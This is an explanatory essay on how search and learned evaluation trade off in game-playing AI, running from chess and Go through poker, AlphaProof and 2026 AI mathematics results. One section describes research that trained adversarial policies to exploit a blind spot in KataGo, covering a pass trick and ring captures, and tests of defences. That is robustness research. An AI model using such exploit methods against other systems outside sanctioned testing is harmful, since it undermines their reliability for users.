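These programs learn from programs that search a tree of moves, although they do not search during a game themselves. DeepMind's networks learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and Leela-CF learned from games in which an earlier network searched 600 nodes for each move. The search therefore happens before the game. This uses more compute in training and less during play, a tradeoff like the one Jones measured in Hex.

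*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) points out that scoring every legal move is also a one-ply search. This is most obvious in Leela-CF, which makes each move and evaluates the resulting position. DeepMind's network receives the original position and the move, and has to compute the result internally, but it still evaluates each move separately. Only the single-pass players choose without comparing moves one by one.

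Ruoss and colleagues' tournament included two networks that played in all three ways:

| Network | One pass | Scores every move | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so scoring all of them takes nearly five doublings of computation. Each of these doublings gained Leela about 26 points. Going from there to 400 simulations takes fewer than four more doublings, and each gained almost 120 points. Tree search uses extra computation better because it concentrates on the promising moves.

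A weaker network can gain even more from search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network whose rating rose from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches a move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

A network can also be trained to predict future moves along with the one it will play. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* describes such a network, which scored 653 points higher than one trained to predict only the next move.

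### Looking ahead inside a network

A network may also learn to look ahead without being explicitly trained to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela T82, using only its policy. T82 is a transformer with 15 layers, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as an older type of network. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every square, so the researchers could see where on the board it stored information.

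The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500 that T82 solved but a much smaller network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If T82 looks ahead, the square h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until White's second move.

To test this, they changed the position slightly, in a way that spoiled the solution but barely affected the smaller network's output. They ran T82 on both versions, copied the numbers for a single square from the changed version into the original, and let the network finish its computation. If the network then gave the knight move a much lower probability, the replaced numbers must have contained information it needed.

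The destination square of the third ply was unusually important in the middle and later layers. Replacing its numbers after one of these layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square with the change and the destination of the first move, no other square had as much as a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

The researchers also found a connection in the network that often carries information from the destination of the third ply back to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

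A small classifier trained to read the third ply from T82's internal numbers was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained network. A classifier may pick up information that the network never uses, so the experiments that changed the network's computation are stronger evidence.

Jenner and colleagues show that T82 looks ahead in some positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. They chose difficult puzzles, most of which begin with a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in the puzzles that don't. They also followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

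*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines. Information about the fifth ply affected T82's choice in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh ply showed weaker signs of an effect and seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which is some evidence that the network compares alternatives.

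A network has a fixed number of layers, so unlike a search program or a grandmaster, it cannot calculate for longer when a position is difficult. Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy stopped improving beyond 16 layers when the number of weights stayed the same.

### Solutions that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move T82 would choose if its computation stopped after a given layer. Its playing strength was 993 after the sixth layer, 1117 after the twelfth and 2268 at the end. But the final stage of the network normally takes its input from the last layer, so this method may underestimate what the earlier layers have computed.

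In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right first move but the full network played a different one. The network solved 23,601 other puzzles of similar difficulty. It still represented the winning line in the puzzles it failed, and Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results for both groups. Most of the correct solutions to the failed puzzles involved a sacrifice, and about two thirds of the moves the network played instead were quiet. Weakening the later layers' preference for safe play led the network to solve 71.7% of these puzzles.

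A one-ply search would probably have prevented many of these mistakes. In 97% of the failed puzzles, the same network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move its policy chose.

Larger networks also make such mistakes. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, which is about the same size as Leela-CF. In one position White could give checkmate in one move, but BT4 gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced the mistake to parts of the network that gave too much weight to defensive duties around a pawn. They also found that BT4 evaluates its candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas an alpha-beta search examines them one after another.

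### Adding a search of almost human size

Schultz and colleagues studied what a small search adds to a network that is already strong. Their model, MAV, has the same design as Google's Gemini language models and 2.7 billion weights, but it was trained only on board games written as text. Given a position, it lists the legal moves with a value for each, and it can also write out the position after a move. It can therefore run a Monte Carlo tree search without a separate program to apply the rules. It updated the board correctly 99.6% of the time even on randomly generated positions unlike those in real games.

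| Simulations per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The first 100 simulations added 65 points to MAV's rating, and each doubling after that added about 51 on average. The rating scale comes from programs playing blitz, which MAV is too slow to play, so the differences between its ratings are more reliable than the ratings themselves.

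Schultz and colleagues say that 100 to 1,000 simulations is comparable to the number of moves a person considers. The low end of that range is closer, since de Groot's grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations. Even then, MAV does more work in 100 simulations than a person does in considering 100 continuations, because it also estimates the values of the moves available in each new position. When the number of simulations is near the human range, most of MAV's strength comes from its judgement.

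The team also trained a version of MAV to write out a small search tree as text before choosing a move. The training examples used values from Stockfish and went up to three plies deep. In one position the model first rated a non-winning queen move best, then searched one ply deeper and found the only winning move. It played better with larger trees, up to two plies deep with four moves considered at each position. Here the model carries out the search itself, so a model that plays without a separate search program may still be searching.

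### The computation behind one move

AlphaZero was rated 2470 with a 400-simulation search, and Leela-CF was rated 2466 by scoring every legal move. The ratings come from separate tournaments with the same reference point. AlphaZero's network needs 1.77 billion arithmetic operations per pass, according to Monroe and Chalmers, so 400 simulations take about 708 billion. Leela-CF used 152 billion. On these figures, Leela-CF's better network let it play about as well as AlphaZero did with search, using about a fifth of the computation.

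Comparing the networks with a conventional engine requires more assumptions. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2850 on a computer that ran 68 million instructions a second. At three minutes a move, that is about 12 billion instructions. Schultz and colleagues rated DeepMind's network at 2926, and Leela-CF in a single pass was 75 points stronger, which puts it at about 3000. If each doubling of instructions adds 100 points, Stockfish 8 would need about 35 billion instructions a move to match Leela-CF.

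| Player at about 3000 | Work for one move |
|---|---|
| Leela-CF, one pass | 7.6 billion arithmetic operations |
| Stockfish 8, alpha-beta search | about 35 billion instructions |

The network's apparent advantage is within the uncertainty. The two ratings come from different groups of opponents, and a discrepancy of 200 points would change the result by a factor of four. Also, a single instruction can perform several arithmetic operations or none. The safest reading is that the two players do a similar amount of work, though Stockfish divides it among a huge number of positions and Leela-CF uses it all on one.

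The result also depends heavily on the network. DeepMind's network needs 427 billion operations to play at a rating of 2926, about 20 times the number of instructions Stockfish 8 would need by the same reasoning. It can still move quickly because graphics processors do many of these operations at once. *CHSM8* measured 23 milliseconds a move.

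## What errors does more search leave uncorrected?

A one-ply search would prevent many of the mistakes that Leela's network T82 makes when it plays without search. Other mistakes persist through searches of millions or even billions of positions.

### Losses just past the last ply

A quiescence search keeps a program from stopping halfway through an exchange, but it mainly follows captures, so it can miss a threat that starts with a quiet move.

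Berliner's *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) named the resulting errors the horizon effect. The horizon is the depth at which the regular search stops. Friedel's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (2020) gives Berliner's best-known example in modern notation. A black pawn attacks a white bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by advancing a pawn to c4, and White cannot save it.

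Suppose the program searches three plies and then follows only captures, in a quiescence search. If it retreats the bishop at once, the three plies are the retreat, Black's pawn move to c4 and any White move. The quiescence search then finds the capture of the bishop. The program also tries pushing a pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats to b3, which uses up the three plies. Black's move to c4 is not a capture, so the quiescence search leaves it out and the program counts the bishop as safe. The program therefore pushes the pawn and loses it for nothing. On its next move the bishop is still in trouble, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), reports programs that went on like this for five or six moves and turned a winning position into a hopeless one.

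With one extra ply, the regular search includes the pawn move to c4, but it is then White's turn. Many quiescence searches let the side to move decline every capture, so the program may still count the bishop as safe. A second extra ply adds White's reply, so it is Black's turn and the program finds the capture. The programmer Richard Greenblatt's early remedy was to extend each new best line by two plies. Berliner objected that this exposes only threats that take one move to carry out, and that a deeper search still has a horizon. A five-ply search, for example, has room for two delaying sacrifices, while a three-ply search has room for one.

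Deeper search still makes the problem rarer, because a program usually has to sacrifice material for each delay. Once the sacrifices needed to push a loss past the horizon are worth more than the loss, the program stops delaying it. Friedel tested the computers of 1983 on an endgame in which many of them gave up four pawns in a row to save a rook, turning a win into a draw. Current programs find in a second or two that Black can abandon the rook and force checkmate in 14 moves.

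Berliner had concluded that programs of this type could never reach master level. The best ones then searched about five plies, and he thought a master had to look at least 14 plies ahead once a game. He may have been right about the depth, but he underestimated how far such programs could be extended. Deep Blue had the same basic structure and followed forcing lines to about 40 plies.

He also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small advantage too early. In one position, White can win a knight for a pawn by advancing the pawn at once. If White moves the bishop twice first, the pawn becomes a queen, and Black cannot stop it even by giving up the knight. A three-ply search finds only the smaller gain and takes it. White faces no threat here, so extending the search along dangerous lines would not help.

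### When deeper search chooses worse moves

Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently discovered games in which a deeper minimax search chooses worse moves, as Zuckerman et al. recount. Researchers call this search pathology.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, analysed games without draws in which a player to move from a won position has m moves that keep the win and n that lose it. Nau assumed that the evaluation function's errors are independent from one position to the next. He proved that for almost every such function, and all but a few values of m and n, the chance of choosing a right move approaches m/(m + n) as the search deepens, provided the search does not reach the end of the game. This is the same chance as picking a move at random.

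The effect is easy to calculate when m and n are both 1 and the evaluation function only labels each position a win or a loss, correctly 90% of the time. If both moves get the same label, the program picks one at random.

| Plies searched | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |

Searching to the second ply already does harm. Both of Black's replies to White's winning move lose, but if either reply is labelled wrongly, the winning move looks like a loss. The chance that both labels are right is only 81%.

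Nau noted that chess and checkers did not seem to suffer from this pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan, in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024), consider *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) the fullest explanation. Pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct scores. Chess has many moves, but a player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead a move later, and programs score positions in hundredths of a pawn. Pearl's Game, in which Nau later demonstrated the effect, lacks this similarity because its final outcomes are independent of one another.

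Nau's model also assumes that all lines end at the same depth. In chess, some lines end early in checkmate, which a program can score without error, and *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites proofs that enough early endings remove the pathology. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that modeling the evaluation errors realistically also removes it. Chess is mostly free of the pathology, but Nau and colleagues found it in some of the game's sub-games.

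Nguyen and Ramanujan extended the question to Monte Carlo tree search. They proved that in artificial games where every wrong move loses, more search can hurt even with a perfect evaluation function, provided the constant C in the UCB formula is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for N simulations. That minimum is about 8,500 at 1,000 simulations. The worked example for Go used 1, so the theorem has little bearing on practical programs. They also observed the effect in experiments on a wide range of artificial games, but did not show it in chess or Go.

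The similarity between neighbouring positions protects chess from pathology, but it also leaves some errors uncorrected. If the evaluation function misjudges a feature that all these positions share, it makes the same error in each, and comparing them cannot reveal it.

### A blind spot in KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such an error in KataGo. They trained an attacking program with a variant of AlphaZero's method. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

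The attacker began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo program. It therefore trained first against an early version without search, then against later versions, and finally against the latest one with up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first attacker beat KataGo with a trick that depended on the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the rules in use. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick by preventing KataGo from passing too early, then trained a new attacker.

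The new attacker won by capturing stones. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, which an amateur would easily do. Instead, it typically estimates its winning chance at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

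The attacker used 600 simulations a move throughout.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that at 4,096 simulations KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker loses even to amateurs.

More search helped KataGo, but slowly. Between 4,096 and 10 million simulations, its score rose from 2.7% to 28%, a gain of about 460 rating points over 11 doublings, or 41 per doubling. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. At the same rate of improvement, KataGo would need four more doublings, and more than 16 hours per move, to score 50%. This estimate is rough because the last match had only 50 games.

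The likely reason is that almost every position in the search tree contains the ring, and the network rates the ring as safe in all of them. Only lines that come close to the capture show otherwise, and the search rarely follows them because the policy network, which was trained on the same games as the value estimate, gives their moves low probability.

People can use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations a move. Other players have since beaten several more programs the same way.

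### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. Within months the original attacker almost always lost. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for a year or more. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the current attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The table gives the results for each defended version against an attacker that learned to beat it.

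| Defended program | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | Attacker's wins at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |

All three attackers still used rings. The defences made KataGo harder to beat than it was in 2022, and sixteen times as much search reduced its losses further. Each doubling of search added 70 rating points for the December 2023 version, but only 30 to 37 for the other two. Tseng and colleagues found that extra search helped markedly less against the strongest attackers than against a copy of the same program with a fixed amount of search.

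The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. The undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through the rounds, with each using 4,096 simulations.

For the third defence, the researchers replaced the type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that it might therefore learn a test for safe groups that fails on large rings. The team trained a transformer, which connects distant points directly, from scratch. It beat Go professionals in two games out of three, but an attacker trained against it still won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations, again with rings. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to defend a ring, but they have not tested this directly.

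Search did correct other weaknesses. One attacker, which left many of its stones open to immediate capture, won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Another got KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repetition would stop it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations and also did worse as the search grew. The trick takes only a few moves to play out, which is probably why KataGo avoids it with a larger search.

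In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to beat them, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. So far, each defended network has learned to handle the rings it trained on but has not learned what those rings have in common, which an amateur can pick up from an explanation.

### Fortresses and trapped pieces

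In chess, neural networks sometimes recognise a long-range feature that a fast search misses, such as a fortress, which is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break however much material it has. The extra material remains in every position the search reaches, so a program that scores material highly keeps reporting a win. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the draw may be 100 plies away.

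Berliner's thesis gives a simple example of a related problem. In one endgame, White is a pawn ahead and wins by walking the king round the side of the board. If each side had one more pawn, on b4 and b5, the position would be a draw, although White would still be a pawn ahead.

Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, while losing to Stockfish, set up a fortress. Without search, their largest transformer assigns a probability of 92.8% to the only drawing move and estimates a 76.3% chance of a draw. Stockfish scored the same position at +7, as if it were seven pawns ahead, after examining 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw.

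In another game between the two programs, Leela, playing Black, advanced a pawn to b4, trapped a white rook on b3 and went on to win. The network ranks this move first, with a probability of 37%, and gives Black a 40.3% chance of winning and a 5.6% chance of losing. Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its score turned against White only several moves later.

To check that the network was responding to the trap, Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, which allows the rook to escape. The probability of the pawn advance fell to 4.8% and Black's winning chance to 17.1%, even though Black was now better off by a pawn.

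These two positions show that such errors occur, but not how often. Monroe and Chalmers develop Leela's networks and chose examples that favour those networks, and Stockfish remains far stronger than any of them playing without search. A network can also misjudge a long-range feature as badly as Stockfish misjudged the fortress, as KataGo did with rings.

### Which errors search can reach

These cases suggest that search corrects an error when a line it can reach exposes the error through a capture, a checkmate or a position that the evaluation function scores correctly. Search would not correct an error that the evaluation function makes in every position the search evaluates.

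The rule has limits. How far a search reaches depends on which moves it examines as well as on speed, so a program that prunes the refuting move, or gives it a very low prior, may not examine it even in a deep search. A shared error also has gradually less effect as more lines get past it, which is how KataGo came to win 28% of its games at 10 million simulations. In games like Nau's, where neighbouring positions have little in common, deeper search leads to worse moves even though the errors are independent.

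A program's errors are also hard to identify in advance. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the rings before their attacker did. Copies of one program share its weaknesses, so matches between them are especially unlikely to reveal such an error. A program can therefore gain rating points in these matches with every doubling of search and still lose to an amateur who knows how to exploit the error.

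## Does extra computation replace expertise outside board games?

Search worked well in chess and Go because those games meet three conditions. The rules specify exactly what each move does, so a program can simulate any line of play. Every game ends in a clear result. A computer can check that result almost instantly, so a program can try millions of lines and keep the ones that work. Other tasks meet these conditions only partly.

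| Task | Exact rules to simulate | Clear result | Cheap checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Yes, but with hidden cards | Yes, but luck affects it | No, it takes thousands of hands |
| Proofs in a formal language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in ordinary language | No | Usually | No, it takes experts |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | Yes, but the player has to discover them | Yes | Yes |

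### Poker, where a bet has no fixed value

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a program cannot search poker as it would search chess. The value of a bet in poker depends on how the player would have acted with different cards, whereas a chess position has the same value whatever the players would have done in other positions.

Suppose a poker pot holds 100 chips and a player with a hopeless hand bets another 100 as a bluff. The bluff gains 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls. The opponent risks 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even when a third of such bets are bluffs. If the player bluffs more often than that, the opponent should always call, and every bluff loses. If the player bluffs less often, an opponent who can beat only a bluff should always fold, and every bluff wins. A program therefore can't score this bluff in isolation and has to decide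 how often to bluff across all the hands it might hold.

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe how their program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in 2017. Libratus first solved a simplified version of the game to produce what they call a blueprint strategy. The blueprint was detailed for the early rounds of betting but only approximate for the later ones, which can unfold in far more ways. When a hand reached a later round, Libratus built a finer model of the rest of the hand and solved it during play. Because of the problem with bluffs, it could not solve that part in isolation, so it made the new solution fit the blueprint for the whole game.

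Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, Pluribus computed its blueprint by playing against copies of itself and used it for the first round of betting. After that, it searched several moves ahead, but not to the end of the hand. The university calls this limited search the main breakthrough. It was hard because opponents can still change how they play after the point where the search stops, so no single score for that point is right. The search therefore lets each player choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand.

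Facebook AI, which took part in the work, reports that Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand if each chip had been worth a dollar. Pluribus played a harder game than Libratus but needed much less hardware. Libratus took about 3 million processor-core hours to train, at a cost of around $100,000, and used 1,200 cores during play. Pluribus cost less than $150 to train and played on 28 cores. So most of the progress between the two came from better methods rather than bigger machines.

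### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics can meet all three conditions if people write it in a formal language. The most widely used one for this work is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The user advances a proof with commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be shown. Proving a theorem then becomes a one-player game in which the tactics are the moves and a proof that Lean accepts is a win.

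In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaZero's method to this game. Their program, AlphaProof, has a 3-billion-weight network that proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search then tries the tactics in Lean, concentrating on the promising ones.

AlphaProof's search differs from AlphaZero's in two ways. A tactic is a string of text, so the program has no finite list of legal moves and must draw candidates from the network. A proof may also split into parts, and the program must prove every one, whereas a player choosing among several moves needs only one that works. AlphaProof scores a split proof by the part that needs the most steps. If one part needs three more steps and the other seven, the score is −7, which encourages the program to split proofs into parts of similar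 difficulty.

Unlike a board game, mathematics also has no starting position from which a program can generate all its training data, so the AlphaProof team used a language model to translate about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were poor, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 219 years on one TPU. By the same crude measure, AlphaZero's self-play for Go took 178 years, though on older chips.

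Hubert and colleagues then measured how many new problems AlphaProof could solve with different amounts of inference compute.

| Computation per problem, on one TPU | High-school competitions | International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
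| 500 days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours is a 360-fold increase, or about 8.5 doublings. Each doubling therefore raised the share of Olympiad problems solved by 1.2 percentage points.

In the last two rows, AlphaProof uses the extra computation for learning. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains its network on them before returning to the original. Computation increases a thousandfold, from 12 hours to 500 days, and each doubling solved about another 1.5% of the Olympiad problems. This is slightly more than the gain from search, although gains usually shrink as computation grows. The comparison is indirect because the team gives no result for 500 days of search alone.

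The main training also reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions couldn't match even with vastly more search. In Jones's experiments with Hex, a program could make up for less training by searching more. AlphaProof's early networks apparently could not, probably because they never generated some of the tactics a proof needed. AlphaProof can search only the tactics its network generates, whereas a Hex program can always try every legal move.

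At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

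### Many attempts and long reasoning

In an interview with Imbue (2023), Noam Brown, who had built the poker programs, pointed out that developers were training ever larger language models but still running them with a fixed amount of inference compute. Developers have since found that they can use more by letting a model reason at length before it answers, or by having it attempt a problem many times and selecting one of the answers.

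The second method depends heavily on how one selects the answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When a model attempts a problem many times, a reliable checker can find the right answer among the attempts if one of them is correct. Without a checker, a common substitute is to take the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts, the same wrong answer in 40%, and scattered wrong answers in the rest. With enough attempts, this method will almost always select the wrong answer.

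| Attempts | Chance of success with a reliable checker | Chance of success with the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | under 0.1% |

Voting helps slightly at first because it eliminates the scattered answers. After that, more attempts make the common mistake more likely to win the vote. MoGo's playouts in Go had the same weakness. The figures in the checker column are optimistic, because attempts by one model tend to share mistakes, and the model may never find the answer to some problems.

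Four of the problems AlphaProof attempted at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad required finding an answer before proving it. A general language model proposed hundreds of candidates, which included the right answer each time. AlphaProof then quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model worked without a formal checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. It kept to the contest's time limits, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Brown, by then at OpenAI, said that the company's earlier o1 model thought for seconds, while this one thought for hours. Former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI, and nobody had independently confirmed the result when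 the article first appeared.

This model had to check each argument itself. Long reasoning can therefore improve answers without an outside checker, as long as the model has learned to detect its own mistakes. People who want to rely on the proofs still have to check them, which is harder for research problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems that leading mathematicians had taken from their own research. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether proofs of such problems are correct without expert review. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, the company first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one and said that at least five were likely correct. More attempts would not have helped much, since OpenAI could not reliably tell which of its proofs were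 correct.

### Research mathematics in 2026

By September 2026, problems with answers a computer can check no longer challenged the best models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. This shows that Astra finds correct answers, but not that it can soundly prove each one.

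OpenAI had already published ten results on open problems in August, including new bounds on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. The results came from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem, and noted that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had tried without success. The model also wrote a Lean version of every proof. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for unproved steps, and Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs do not use it.

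In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the work used many AI agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

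Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts how Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean version did not match the written paper, a problem that computers had not detected. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Lean guarantees only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that this statement is the one mathematicians care about, and that the paper explains the same argument. A mistranslation was harmless during AlphaProof's training, but it matters when people want to learn from the result.

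On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so if each group answers one problem, the model made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean is good at catching this kind of error. Mint reported that the company also revised 14 other manuscripts. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results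 had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the others to be right or repairable, but thinks some contain errors that may be serious.

Later in October, OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and its disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third result is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles. OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is convincing.

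| Result | Check |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof's three Olympiad problems, 2024 | Lean checked every proof |
| OpenAI's five Olympiad problems, 2025 | Former medallists graded them |
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Lean checked every proof |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Lean checked a proof that differs from the paper |
| OpenAI's 372 groups of results, October 2026 | Lean versions exist for about 42% of the main results |
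| Yang–Mills, October 2026 | A committee is reviewing an unpublished proof |

The model can now produce arguments faster than people can check them, so checking limits the gains from more computation. Formalising more of the proofs would help, and machines are getting better at that too. A public leaderboard for Lean ranks systems on formalisation problems that its organisers chose to be mostly out of reach at launch. At the start of June 2026, the leading system had solved 45. Three months later, a different system led with 264, although the organisers had added problems in the meantime.

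### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a player can work out the rules and goal of simple turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of the games. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, which the ARC Prize Foundation set by testing about 500 members of the public.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026. The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its actions. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down from one action to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed the history when it got too long.

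The two headline scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare them row by row.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Cost, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
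| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

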